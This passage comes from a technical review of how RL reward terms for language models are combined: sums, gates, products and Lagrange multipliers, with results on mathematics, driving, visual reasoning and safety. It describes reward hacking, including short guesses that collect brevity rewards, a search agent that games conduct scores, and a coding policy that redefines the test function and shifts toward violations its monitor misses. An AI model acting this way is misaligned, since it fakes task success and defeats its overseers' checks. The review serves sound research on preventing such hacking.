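For a product, the difference is

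R(S − mean S) + mean S · (R − mean R) − covariance of R and S

Whether the reward is a sum or a product, GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of its own totals. The sum gives shortness a weight of λ whether the response is right or wrong. The product weights shortness by the task reward R, so shortness has no effect when a response earns no task reward.

Suppose a group has two correct answers with S at 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with S at 0.9 and 0.5. With λ = 1, the sum puts the wrong answers 0.3 and 0.7 below the group mean, so the policy learns that a short failure is better than a long one. The product puts both wrong answers 0.35 below the mean.

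GR³ sets

S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α at 0.33, the value the researchers used for mathematics, S is 0.75 for a response of average length and 0.60 for one twice as long. Cutting an average-length response to almost nothing raises its reward by at most a third. A guess must therefore succeed at least three-quarters as often as an average-length attempt to match its average reward.

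The researchers compared training runs that added the task reward and the length term with runs that multiplied them. With the sum, responses quickly became shorter and the task reward fell at every λ they tried. With the product, the task reward kept improving. They plot these runs but don't list the scores. A sum with a very small λ should behave almost like training without a length term, unless normalisation restores the term's influence. The sum may therefore have failed at every λ because it was combined with GRPO, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

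GR³ also did well against GRPO without a length term. The next table shows accuracy in per cent and average tokens for two DeepSeek-R1 models.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before RL | 30.0 | 16,531 | 83.9 | 5,399 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 39.6 | 13,054 | 85.6 | 7,138 |
| 1.5B, GR³ | 45.2 | 8,381 | 89.3 | 2,214 |
| 7B, before RL | 52.4 | 13,213 | 92.1 | 3,994 |
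| 7B, GRPO | 57.1 | 11,079 | 92.1 | 5,006 |
| 7B, GR³ | 60.1 | 7,923 | 94.0 | 1,764 |

These results show that a length term doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The researchers suggest that shorter responses concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter.

The product still has a strength, α, to tune, although Li, Lou and colleagues say that it eliminates the trade-off coefficient λ. Setting α to 1 made responses much shorter but improved accuracy less. They choose α in a short calibration run, taking the largest value at which a top-scoring response of average length almost always stays at or above the group mean.

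### When a product and a gated sum are the same

Many designers already avoid the shortcut by adding the length penalty to the task reward only when the answer is correct. Li, Lou and colleagues prove that, when the task reward is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to multiplying the task reward by S = 1 + λP, where λP is the length penalty and P is negative. Under both rules, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 + λP. For tasks with a right answer, the important choice is therefore whether to gate the length term, and multiplication is one way to do that.

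A gated penalty can still damage the task if its length term is badly designed. The researchers tested an earlier method that penalises correct answers according to how many standard deviations they are above the group's average length. On easy problems, the lengths in a group hardly differ, so a few extra tokens incur a large penalty. After 800 steps, 1.5B models trained this way matched plain GRPO on AIME 2024, at about 41 per cent. On the easier MATH-500 they scored 76.0 and 60.5 per cent with two penalty strengths, compared with 87.2 for GRPO and 88.7 for GR³. Asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, one of these models wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2i. (The right answer is −2 + 7i.)

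The equivalence no longer holds when the task reward is a continuous score from a reward model. The designer must then choose a threshold τ for that score, above which the length penalty applies. In chat training, every threshold that Li, Lou and colleagues tried gave a lower task reward than plain GRPO and made responses shorter than the original model's. The product matched GRPO's task reward while controlling length. On Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in response length, while GRPO reached 90.6 and doubled the length.

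The researchers blame the sudden change at the threshold. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1. A response that scores 0.49 keeps its full score, but improving it slightly to 0.52 lowers its reward to 0.42. A bonus added above the threshold would avoid this, because the reward would jump up there instead of down.

That explanation may be incomplete. In the chat runs α was only 0.00133, so if the gated versions used the same value, the drop at the threshold was about 0.001 for a response of average length. A drop that small matters only if the rewards within a group are almost equal, which can happen once most of them are close to 1.

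*SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a softer product to penalize faults in reasoning steps, such as redundancy and errors. Each fault multiplies the reward by 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps with that fault and λ is below 1, so no single fault can reduce the reward to zero. Brevity also cannot make up for a lack of useful steps.

Gates also help with rewards for longer reasoning. *CODA* (2026) gives a bonus for length on hard questions, but only to correct answers. When wrong answers also earned the bonus, responses grew much longer and accuracy on AIME 2025 did not improve.

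### Long correct answers below the average

Under GRPO, a gated length term can lower the probability of correct answers, because the advantage depends on the group mean. Vollmer (2026) proves this in *Think Twice* and reports a possible case from training a 10-billion-parameter model. Correct answers shorter than the group's median earned a reward of 1, longer correct answers earned 0.5, and wrong answers earned 0.

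If 12 of 16 answers are correct and half of those are long, the mean reward is 0.5625. Every long correct answer earns less than the mean, so it becomes less likely. With these rewards and half the correct answers long, this happens whenever more than two-thirds of the group is correct. The policy therefore learns to avoid long correct solutions on easy problems.

Vollmer's model at first improved as its responses got shorter, but later got worse. At step 40 it scored 43.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a median response length of 1,122 tokens. By step 78, when more groups had passed the two-thirds mark, it scored 34.3 per cent with a median of 676 tokens. Its score on a mathematics contest fell from 42.4 per cent at step 50 to 24.2 per cent at step 78.

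To fix this, Vollmer sets any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. Vollmer trained other versions of the model with this change but did not rerun the one that had declined, so the cause is plausible but unconfirmed. The same problem occurs in GR³ when every answer in a group is correct, however small α is, so Li, Lou and colleagues exclude such groups from training.

### Weaker weights and a gate on the same model

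Liu and colleagues come closest to comparing a gate with a weaker penalty. They again used DeepSeek-R1-7B and the 4,000-token limit from their mathematics experiment, keeping the correctness reward at 1. Every short answer earned the length reward in some runs, and only correct short answers did in others. They varied the weight on the length reward and trained with both GRPO and GDPO, their method of normalising each reward separately. The table shows results on AIME 2024, where "too long" is the percentage of responses over 4,000 tokens.

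| Who earns the length reward | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Any short answer | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| Any short answer | 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| Correct short answers | 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| Correct short answers | 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
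| Correct short answers | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

Before this training, the model's accuracy was 55.4 per cent, and 85.6 per cent of its responses exceeded the limit. Every run without the gate ended with accuracy below 55.4 per cent.

Halving the weight barely changed how often responses were too long. Liu and colleagues conclude that a policy tends to maximise the easier reward whatever its weight, unless the weight is small enough to offset the difference in difficulty. With the gate, the policy also met the length limit less quickly at the start of training, and correctness dipped only slightly before recovering.

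Under GDPO with the penalty at full weight, the gate raised accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but over-length responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Part of the gain may therefore come from looser enforcement of the length limit. Under GRPO, lowering the penalty's weight to 0.25 worked better than gating it at full weight. Both runs reached 53.3 per cent accuracy, but the gated run produced six times as many over-length responses. Across all five test sets, the ungated run was slightly more accurate on average, at 68.8 per cent compared with 68.3, and broke the limit far less often.

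The GDPO column suggests the gate may do more than loosen the length limit. Lowering the gated weight from 1 to 0.25 nearly tripled the share of over-length responses, but accuracy stayed at 57.7 per cent. If extra room to reason explained the whole gain, accuracy should have risen further. AIME is a small test, so this is weak evidence.

None of these runs produced anything like the nine-token guesses. A limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room for reasoning, so a policy can often earn both rewards with one response that tries to solve the problem, and it gains nothing by cutting a 3,000-token solution to nine tokens.

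### A search agent that looked better as it got worse

A case that does not involve a length reward comes from the search agent in Verma's *What Broke & Why*. Before the failed runs with separate normalisation, Verma trained the agent on a weighted sum of the same five scores:

F1 + grounding − search cost − redundancy − invalid actions

with a weight on each term after the first. F1 is the accuracy score, measured as the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the reference answer, and grounding is the score for support from the retrieved text.

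At step 500, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly on 26.8 per cent of questions. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 per cent. The agent made about one search per question and scored 88 per cent on grounding, so it was earning the rewards for good conduct while answering fewer questions correctly. Around step 1,302, responses grew until they hit the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

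Verma then put the other four terms behind a smooth gate:

F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − search cost − redundancy − invalid actions)

The factor in front of the brackets is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so a nearly correct answer earns some credit for good conduct and a completely wrong one earns none. The gate also applies to the penalties, so a completely wrong answer no longer loses anything for redundant searches.

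Verma reports that the gate ended the reward hacking, but in the book's later comparisons the agent without the gate "survives but worse". Training on F1 alone led to collapse and needless searches. A gate with a constant weight did worst of the four variants Verma tested, so adding a gate was not enough by itself.

These are one practitioner's small-scale runs, on a 4-billion-parameter model with a small trainable adapter. Early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, which Verma estimates gives a margin of error of 16 points for each dataset. In two later evaluations with 500 questions per dataset, the same version of the agent scored 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, a larger gap than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9. The case clearly illustrates the shortcut, but it cannot show how common it is.

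### When a sum should be safe

A weighted sum should avoid this failure if, on each prompt, giving up the task lowers the expected task reward by more than the weight times the increase in the easy score. The risk is highest on hard prompts, where the policy has little task reward to lose. Filtering out prompts that the policy almost never solves and dropping groups in which every response fails would both help.

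The *DAPO* length penalty largely meets this condition, because only the longest responses gain reward by getting shorter. A reward for correct formatting is also fairly safe, because a policy can usually format an answer properly and still solve the problem. Once every response earns the format reward, it no longer affects the GRPO advantage. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves this for any added reward that becomes constant.

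An experiment would have to compare a gate and a weaker penalty at equal strictness to separate their effects. In the AIME results above, every ungated run exceeded the limit in at most 4.9 per cent of responses, and every gated run did so in at least 12.3 per cent. Adding ungated runs with weights of 0.1 and 0.05, and gated runs with weights above 1, might make the two ranges overlap. Researchers could then compare accuracy at the same over-length rate, with several seeds for each setting.

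A further control would give every short answer, right or wrong, the length reward multiplied by the share of answers in the group that are correct. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each short answer would get a quarter of the usual length reward. The length reward would then weaken on hard prompts, as it does with a gate, but would not depend on whether the individual answer is correct. If the gate still gave higher accuracy at the same over-length rate, the advantage would come from making each answer's length reward depend on whether that answer is correct.

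## What direct comparisons on the same task found

Girgis and colleagues ran the fullest comparison, training the same driving model in nine ways, using weighted sums, a gated score and Lagrange multipliers. The runs with multipliers scored highest, and every run without them ended up scoring below the starting model. Constraints also did better in smaller comparisons on arithmetic, visual reasoning and response length, but in several of these the constrained method had information or tuning that the other methods did not.

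### A driving model trained nine ways

The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, takes in a traffic scene and writes the car's path for the next four seconds as text. After training it on recorded driving, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes. The benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, gives each path a score of

(product of four pass-or-fail checks) × (weighted average of five driving qualities)

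The checks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. Failing any check reduces the score to zero. Progress along the route makes up 5/16 of the average, and the rest covers comfort, lane keeping and the time to a possible collision.

Stage 1 tests the model on 450 real scenes. Stage 2 uses 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car starts out of position and has to recover.

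The weighted sums combined the average with three of the checks, leaving out the traffic-light check because the model almost always passed it. One version gave all four terms a weight of 0.25. The tuned version gave 0.8 to staying on the road, the check the starting model failed most often, 0.1 to avoiding collisions, and 0.05 each to direction and the average.

The runs with multipliers maximised the average while requiring a 99 per cent pass rate on each of the three checks. The four weights added to 1, so a failing check could take nearly all the weight. The last three columns below are stage 1 results.

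| Training | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | Stays on road | Avoids collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 |
| Equal weights, summed first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.625 | 0.891 | 0.968 |
| Equal weights, standardised separately | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.661 | 0.908 | 0.954 |
| Tuned weights, summed first | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.643 | 0.887 | 0.967 |
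| Tuned weights, standardised separately | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.890 |
| Gated score, GRPO | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| Gated score, PPO | 0.589 | 0.415 | 0.731 | 0.944 | 0.862 |
| Multipliers, PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.986 | 0.721 |
| Multipliers, GRPO, summed first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 |
| Multipliers, GRPO, standardised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 |

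Replacing tuned weights with multipliers made more difference than changing the order of normalisation. At stage 1, multipliers added 0.28 when the scores were summed before being standardised, and 0.15 when each score was standardised separately. Standardising the scores separately added between 0.03 and 0.16.

PPO with multipliers performed best at stage 2. It produced the most cautious driving, with the fewest collisions and the least progress, and this caution may have helped when the car had to recover from a bad position. It also needed a critic, a second 3-billion-parameter network.

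The small gaps at the top of the stage 1 ranking may be due to chance. If scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is plausible when many are zero and most others are high, the average over 450 scenes has a standard error of about 0.02. The researchers used five random seeds for their grid experiment but report a single figure per method for driving, where each run took nearly 20 hours on eight GPUs. The gaps between the multipliers and the other methods are much larger and appear with both PPO and GRPO.

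### Why training on the score lowered it

The gated runs trained directly on the benchmark's score, but that score fell from 0.651 to 0.612 with GRPO and to 0.589 with PPO. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to the multiplication, because a path that fixes one of two violations receives no reward for doing so.

This closed-gate problem is probably only part of the explanation, because the gate was usually open at the start. No scene can score above 1, so the starting average of 0.651 means the model already passed every check in at least 65 per cent of the stage 1 scenes.

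GRPO has a different problem when all 16 sampled paths pass the gate. Their scores then differ only in progress, comfort and the other averaged qualities, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up even tiny differences. If each path has a 1 per cent chance of causing a collision, 85 per cent of groups contain no collision and so give no direct signal to avoid one. Many of those groups reward the car for getting further along the route. After training, the GRPO model made more progress and had more collisions, which fits this account.

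PPO also did badly with the gated score, even though it doesn't standardise within groups, so something else must have contributed. One possible cause is that a gated score can't shift weight to the weakest check, as multipliers can. With multipliers and separate standardisation, the pass rate for staying on the road improved within about 1,000 steps while progress fell. Around step 2,500, collisions increased and the weight shifted towards preventing them.

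The 99 per cent requirement may also have provided a safety margin for harder scenes. The best GRPO model met the road requirement in training but stayed on the road in only 92.8 per cent of stage 1 scenes, which the benchmark's designers chose to be difficult.

### The weighted sums missed their own target

The tuned sum gave 0.8 of its weight to staying on the road, yet when the scores were summed first, the pass rate on that check fell from 78.9 to 64.3 per cent. The stage 1 figures show that the model even got worse at its own training objective. Before training, the three checks contributed

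0.1 × 0.953 + 0.8 × 0.789 + 0.05 × 0.978 = 0.775

to the weighted sum. Afterwards they contributed 0.647. The remaining term can add at most 0.05, so the trained model scored below 0.70 on a sum that had started at 0.775 or more.

A model that had maximised this sum on these scenes would not have produced this result. Either training failed to raise the sum, or the gains on the training scenes didn't carry over to the harder test scenes. Either way, the result is little evidence about whether some fixed weights could have reached a good trade-off. Repeating the run with the multipliers frozen at their final values would have tested that more directly.

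*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots inside a learned simulation, uses the same combination of multipliers and separate standardisation. It argues that under a fixed penalty, a high-reward action can remain favoured even when it exceeds the cost limit. The same can happen with a multiplier until it has risen far enough.

### Arithmetic with correctness as the constraint

Girgis and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The objective was brevity, and the constraints were correctness, correct formatting and a whole-number answer. The required rate of correct answers was 75 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 90 per cent for the 3-billion and 95 per cent for the 7-billion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

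| Method | 1.5B correct | 1.5B tokens | 3B correct | 3B tokens | 7B correct | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, PPO | 60.4 | 347 | 64.2 | 753 | 89.1 | 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9 | 297 | 77.0 | 330 | 76.8 | 127 |
| Multipliers, GRPO, summed first | 64.0 | 247 | 75.1 | 335 | 73.1 | 120 |
| Multipliers, GRPO, standardised separately | 71.2 | 293 | 80.2 | 350 | 88.7 | 257 |

The clearest result is at 1.5B, where multipliers with separate standardisation beat GDPO by 8 points at almost the same length. At 7B the lead grows to 12 points, but the GDPO model wrote half as much, so the two models trade off accuracy and length differently.

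In the 7B result, the model may have given up accuracy to collect a brevity reward. NVIDIA's researchers had already shown that GDPO kept more accuracy when only correct answers could earn that reward. Girgis and colleagues mention this option when they describe GDPO, but they don't say whether their baseline used it or how they weighted its rewards. If every short answer earned the full brevity reward, a gate or a smaller weight might have closed much of the gap.

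A multiplier alone did not prevent the problem. When the researchers summed the scores first, the 7B model answered only 73.1 per cent of the test problems correctly, despite a multiplier and a 95 per cent correctness requirement. No method met its correctness requirement on the test set at any model size. The comparison also has no run trained on correctness alone, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the best method lost by shortening answers.

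### Fixed against adaptive weights in visual reasoning

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of constraint. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about where things are in an image. With a reward for correct, well-formatted answers, accuracy rose from 57.7 to 65.1 per cent over 1,000 steps, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer also rose, from 7.4 to 26.1 per cent. In one example, the reasoning led to a lamp, but the final answer was a box.

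To prevent this, they added three scores, which measure whether the reasoning leads to the answer given, how many of its claims about the image are true, and how accurately the model marks the relevant regions. Their method uses a multiplier, which starts at 1 and cannot exceed 5, to keep the average of each score above a threshold. It also standardises each score separately. The first two scores count only when the answer is correct. Without this gate, the model could satisfy the constraints with coherent wrong answers.

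They compared this with two rewards that combine the scores before standardising. With A for a correct answer, F for correct format, K for consistency and G for marked regions, these are

sum: (A + A·K + F·G) / 3

product: (A·K + F·G) / 2

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Contradictory reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Sum | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Product | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Multiplier on consistency only | 66.2 | 0.5 |
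| All three scores, weights fixed at 1 | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| All three scores, multipliers | 67.2 | 1.7 |

The sum is partly gated, because consistency counts only for correct answers. Unlike the product, it still gives some reward to a correct answer with contradictory reasoning. Similarly, in the earlier mathematics experiment, models did better when long correct answers kept half their reward. The product's lack of partial reward could explain why it lost accuracy, but not why so much contradictory reasoning remained, and the paper gives no specific reason for that.

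The last two rows differ only in whether they use a fixed weight or a multiplier. The multipliers raised accuracy by 0.8 points and slightly increased contradictory reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues conclude that separate standardisation is the "primary driver" of the improvement and that adaptive weights add to it.

Even the smaller claim about adaptive weights is uncertain. The accuracy figure averages seven test sets equally, though one has only 150 questions. If the questions are independent, each average has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is as large as the difference between the averages. The comparison also used only one, untuned setting of the fixed weights, so a short search might have found a better one.

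More than half of the overall 2-point gain in accuracy over the task reward came from one test set, MindCube, where accuracy rose from 41.7 to 49.3 per cent. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the other sets. Contradictory reasoning fell by a much larger amount, and it fell on every set.

The benefit of standardising the consistency score separately must come from groups in which consistency varies, where it keeps the other scores from outweighing consistency. A score that is the same for every response in a group contributes nothing, whether the scores are standardised before or after they are summed. This contradicts the explanation given by Kancheti and colleagues, who argue that summing first can erase such a constant score and that standardising it separately avoids this.

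### A token budget instead of a length penalty

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, replaced the usual fixed length penalty with a budget B for the average response length. Each response to a mathematics problem earns

correctness − λ · max(0, length/B − 1)

The training program updates λ after each batch in the usual way, by comparing the average length with B. The cost is clipped so that responses within the budget incur no penalty, whereas a linear cost penalises them too. With a linear cost, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses fell below ten tokens and its training accuracy dropped from 40 to 8 per cent. The model later recovered and ended level with the version trained with the clipped cost.

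They also cap λ at B/(maximum length − B). With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, the cap is 1/3. A correct answer of maximum length then loses at most 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it never scores below a wrong answer that stays within the budget.

The next table gives average accuracy and length on four mathematics test sets for models trained from DeepScaleR-1.5B. L1-Max trains a model to meet a target length, Efficient-Reasoning uses a fixed penalty coefficient, and ThinkPrune gradually lowers the maximum length. The three runs with a fixed λ used the same clipped cost as the multiplier method, with a budget of 1,000.

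| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1 | 5,176 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 48.4 | 3,484 |
| L1-Max | 45.4 | 2,231 |
| Efficient-Reasoning | 47.2 | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7 | 2,819 |
| λ fixed at 0.001 | 46.8 | 3,396 |
| λ fixed at 0.01 | 45.6 | 2,897 |
| λ fixed at 0.05 | 41.5 | 1,528 |
| Multiplier, budget 1,000 | 47.1 | 1,643 |
| Multiplier, budget 2,000 | 50.3 | 2,462 |

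This is stronger evidence for a changing weight than the visual reasoning result. With a budget of 1,000, the multiplier gave higher accuracy and much shorter responses than a fixed λ of 0.01. A fixed λ of 0.05 gave only slightly shorter responses than the multiplier, and its accuracy was 5.5 points lower. A fixed λ between these two values could match the multiplier only if it were more accurate than both.

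A possible reason is that the multiplier can reach exactly zero. Liu, Zhao and colleagues sum the scores before standardising, so even a tiny positive λ applies the length penalty at full strength in groups where every answer is correct. When the average length stays below the budget, the multiplier falls to zero and training continues on correctness alone, which allows a recovery that a fixed positive λ does not.

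The researchers varied the multiplier's step size tenfold with a budget of 1,500, and accuracy stayed between 47.6 and 48.3 per cent. Dhillon and colleagues had found learned multipliers far more sensitive to this setting. The ceiling on λ may have helped, since it prevents the multiplier from growing without limit.

The model met its token budget in training but not in testing. With a budget of 1,000, it averaged 1,643 tokens on the test sets, which included harder problems and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per response. The theoretical guarantee is also loose. It allows clipping the cost to reduce accuracy by up to the budget divided by the maximum length, which is 50 percentage points for a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000.

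On the larger Qwen3-8B, the multiplier with a budget of 1,000 tokens cut length from 2,042 tokens under ordinary GRPO to 1,096, but accuracy fell from 55.0 to 52.2 per cent. L1-Max was slightly less accurate, at 51.6 per cent, and its responses were slightly longer, at 1,192 tokens.

### Minimising length subject to a pass rate

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, reversed the problem by minimising response length on each question while requiring the model to answer it correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Their method, PALU, starts from a Lagrangian but replaces the multiplier with a switch that controls how many tokens the model may write.

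In the main experiment, the model answers each question eight times per pass through the data. If at least seven answers are correct, the program lowers that question's length cut-off by the difference between the longest and median lengths of the correct answers. If those lengths are 6,000 and 4,000 tokens, the cut-off falls by 2,000. If fewer than seven answers are correct, the cut-off returns to 16,000. The reward has no length term, but a response that reaches the cut-off before giving its answer receives no reward.

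The method raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average accuracy on five test sets from 48.6 to 56.2 per cent and cut its average output length from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens. ThinkPrune reached 51.2 per cent with 4,877 tokens, and L1-Max reached 48.5 per cent with 3,215. AutoThink came closest in accuracy, reaching 55.7 per cent with 4,893 tokens after three stages of training.

The comparison doesn't include ordinary GRPO on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from the constraint. Reinforcement learning alone can produce a sizeable gain in this model. DeepScaleR-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning, scored 51.1 per cent in tests by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, compared with 46.7 per cent for the original.

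The two budget methods also gave different results from the same starting model. On the four test sets both papers used, PALU raised accuracy by 4.7 points with an average length of about 3,600 tokens, while the multiplier lowered it by 2.1 points with an average of about 2,900. The multiplier runs capped training responses at 4,000 tokens, whereas PALU started with a cap of 16,000 and trained for longer, so this gap doesn't show which form of constraint is better.

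Gao and colleagues also trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science questions. They compared PALU with the *DAPO* length penalty and with a maximum length that falls in stages, both aiming at 8,000 tokens. The smallest model already averaged about 6,500 tokens on science questions, so neither of these methods shortened its responses there much. PALU shortened responses in every domain with the same 80 per cent requirement. A lower target for science could have fixed the other methods, but choosing one would have required measuring the response lengths first.

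### What a threshold contains

The constrained methods often received more information about the task than the fixed weights they beat.

| Study | Model size | Fixed-weight settings | Constraint settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girgis and colleagues, driving | 3B | Two sets of weights | 99% on every check |
| Girgis and colleagues, arithmetic | 1.5B to 7B | GDPO weights not stated | Correctness requirement set for each size |
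| Kancheti and colleagues | 7B | One, all weights at 1 | Three thresholds, a step size and a cap |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | 1.5B | Three values of λ | A budget, a step size and a ceiling |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.5B to 14B | One length target of 8,000 tokens | One pass rate and a step size |

In the driving task, the 99 per cent requirement matches the evaluation, which gives a score of zero if any check fails. Under equal weights, a failed check removes only a quarter of the maximum reward. In the arithmetic task, the researchers set lower requirements for smaller models, based on what each size could achieve, because an impossible requirement can stall training.

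Choosing fixed weights, like choosing thresholds, requires knowing how accurate the model is. Li, Woo and colleagues calculated, for one example, how much more weight correctness needs than brevity before GRPO settles on a longer, more accurate action over a short, mostly wrong one. The minimum ratio is about 1.1 when the longer action is right 91 per cent of the time, and 3.9 when it is right only 37 per cent of the time. Weights that suit a strong model can therefore fail on a weak one, so a fair comparison would adjust them for each model as carefully as the thresholds.

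Thresholds are still easier to set, because a designer can read a suitable pass rate or length off the starting model's results.

### How far the results apply to harmful content

None of these tasks closely resembles preventing harmful answers. A program can count tokens exactly and check whether a simulated car has left the road. Detecting harm usually requires a learned judge, and a multiplier enforces whatever that judge measures. A 99 per cent pass rate may also be too low, since it would allow 10,000 harmful answers across a million dangerous requests.

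The benchmark's formula also favours constraints, which safety tests may not do. A scene with a violation earns no credit for progress, so a method that sacrifices progress to avoid violations does well. In text safety, excessive caution makes a model less useful because it refuses harmless requests.

By contrast, in the nearest comparison on text, Pandit and colleagues found that a fixed hinge penalty produced more safe responses than a multiplier when both used the same cost model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also gives some support to a constant weight. It estimates λ once on a small calibration set, then uses it to choose among a frozen model's responses. Picking the best of several complete responses this way worked better than the other methods it tested for steering a frozen model, and came close to fine-tuned models. Because this method doesn't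 train the policy, the result doesn't show whether a constant weight would work as well during reinforcement learning.

*SafeCap* (2026) compares reward formulas for safety in models that read images. One penalises risk linearly, and another, labelled Lagrangian, penalises only risk above a target level, much like a hinge. After 200 training steps, both improved safety over the paper's own objective in one of its two test formats, and both lowered usefulness. The linear penalty improved safety more.

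Part of that gain may have come from refusing more often. In a later comparison on two safety tests, the model trained with the linear penalty refused 63.4 per cent of prompts on FigStep and 29.6 per cent on VLSBench, compared with 55.2 and 21.7 per cent for the model trained with the paper's own objective. Both models refused less than 2 per cent of prompts on two general test sets. *SafeCap* omits the penalty weights on the grounds that the comparison concerns the form of the reward. But a heavier weight can increase refusals by itself, so the effect of the reward's form is unclear without those values.

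## What happens when the penalty signal is wrong

A detector of harmful or dishonest responses can miss violations or flag good responses. A small model shows how these errors affect the four methods.

Suppose an honest response earns a reward of 1, a violation earns 1.5, and a detector catches each violation with probability q. A gate gives flagged responses zero reward, so a violation earns 1.5(1 − q) on average. If q is below 1/3, this is still more than an honest response earns.

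Under a subtractive penalty, a violation earns 1.5 − νq on average, which is less than 1 if ν is above 0.5/q. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for a weak detector. If q is 0.2, any weight above 2.5 is enough. But the penalty also applies to honest responses that the detector flags by mistake. If the detector flags 5 per cent of honest responses, the weight has to exceed 0.5/(q − 0.05).

| Violations caught | Average reward for a violation under a gate | Weight needed, no false flags | Weight needed, 5% false flags | Average charge to an honest response at that weight |
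|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 0.50 |

Individual penalties can be much larger than the averages in the last column. In the bottom row, a falsely flagged response receives a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, whereas a gate would only reduce its reward to 0. If the false flags follow a pattern, such as medical answers that mention poison, the policy learns to avoid those answers.

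A Lagrange multiplier reaches the weight of 2.5 automatically, but it depends on the measured violation rate. If the limit is 2 per cent and the detector catches only a fifth of violations, λ starts to rise only when more than 10 per cent of responses are violations. If the policy then shifts to violations that the detector misses, the measured rate falls and so does λ. False flags push λ up instead. If the detector flags 5 per cent of honest responses, even a policy that is always honest exceeds the limit, and λ keeps rising.

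With separate normalisation, the weight needed depends on how common violations are. Let p be their share of a large group, with no false flags. The weight w on the standardised penalty must exceed

√((1 − pq) / (q(1 − p)))

For q = 0.2, the weight must exceed 2.3 to deter violations when they make up a tenth of the group, 3.0 when they make up half, and 6.4 when they make up nine-tenths. A weight of 2.5 would therefore deter violations while they are rare but reinforce them once they are common. The threshold does not depend on the size of the gain from cheating, because standardising removes it.

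### Random and systematic misses

In the model, the detector misses violations at random. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested the case where the misses follow a pattern. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, with a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The policy could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests.

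They calculate that, with a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time, cheating earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt earns about 1.25. These figures fit a penalty of 3 and an honest success rate of 35 per cent:

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

On the same assumptions, the penalty stops deterring cheating when accuracy falls below 82.5 per cent. A gate would keep deterring it until accuracy fell to about 69 per cent, because a gate removes 3.5 in reward from a caught cheat but only 1.55 on average from a falsely flagged attempt.

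In the experiment, simulated detectors with random errors and an accuracy of 70 or 90 per cent did at least as well as real detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Most runs with the real detectors still ended in cheating. The real detectors' errors followed patterns, and training moved the policy towards the violations they missed. In the small model, q therefore falls during training. If it reaches zero, neither a gate nor any penalty weight can help.

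Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for correctness. Only the heavier penalties reduced cheating, but when the penalty was heaviest and proportional to the detector's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into almost entirely wrong answers.

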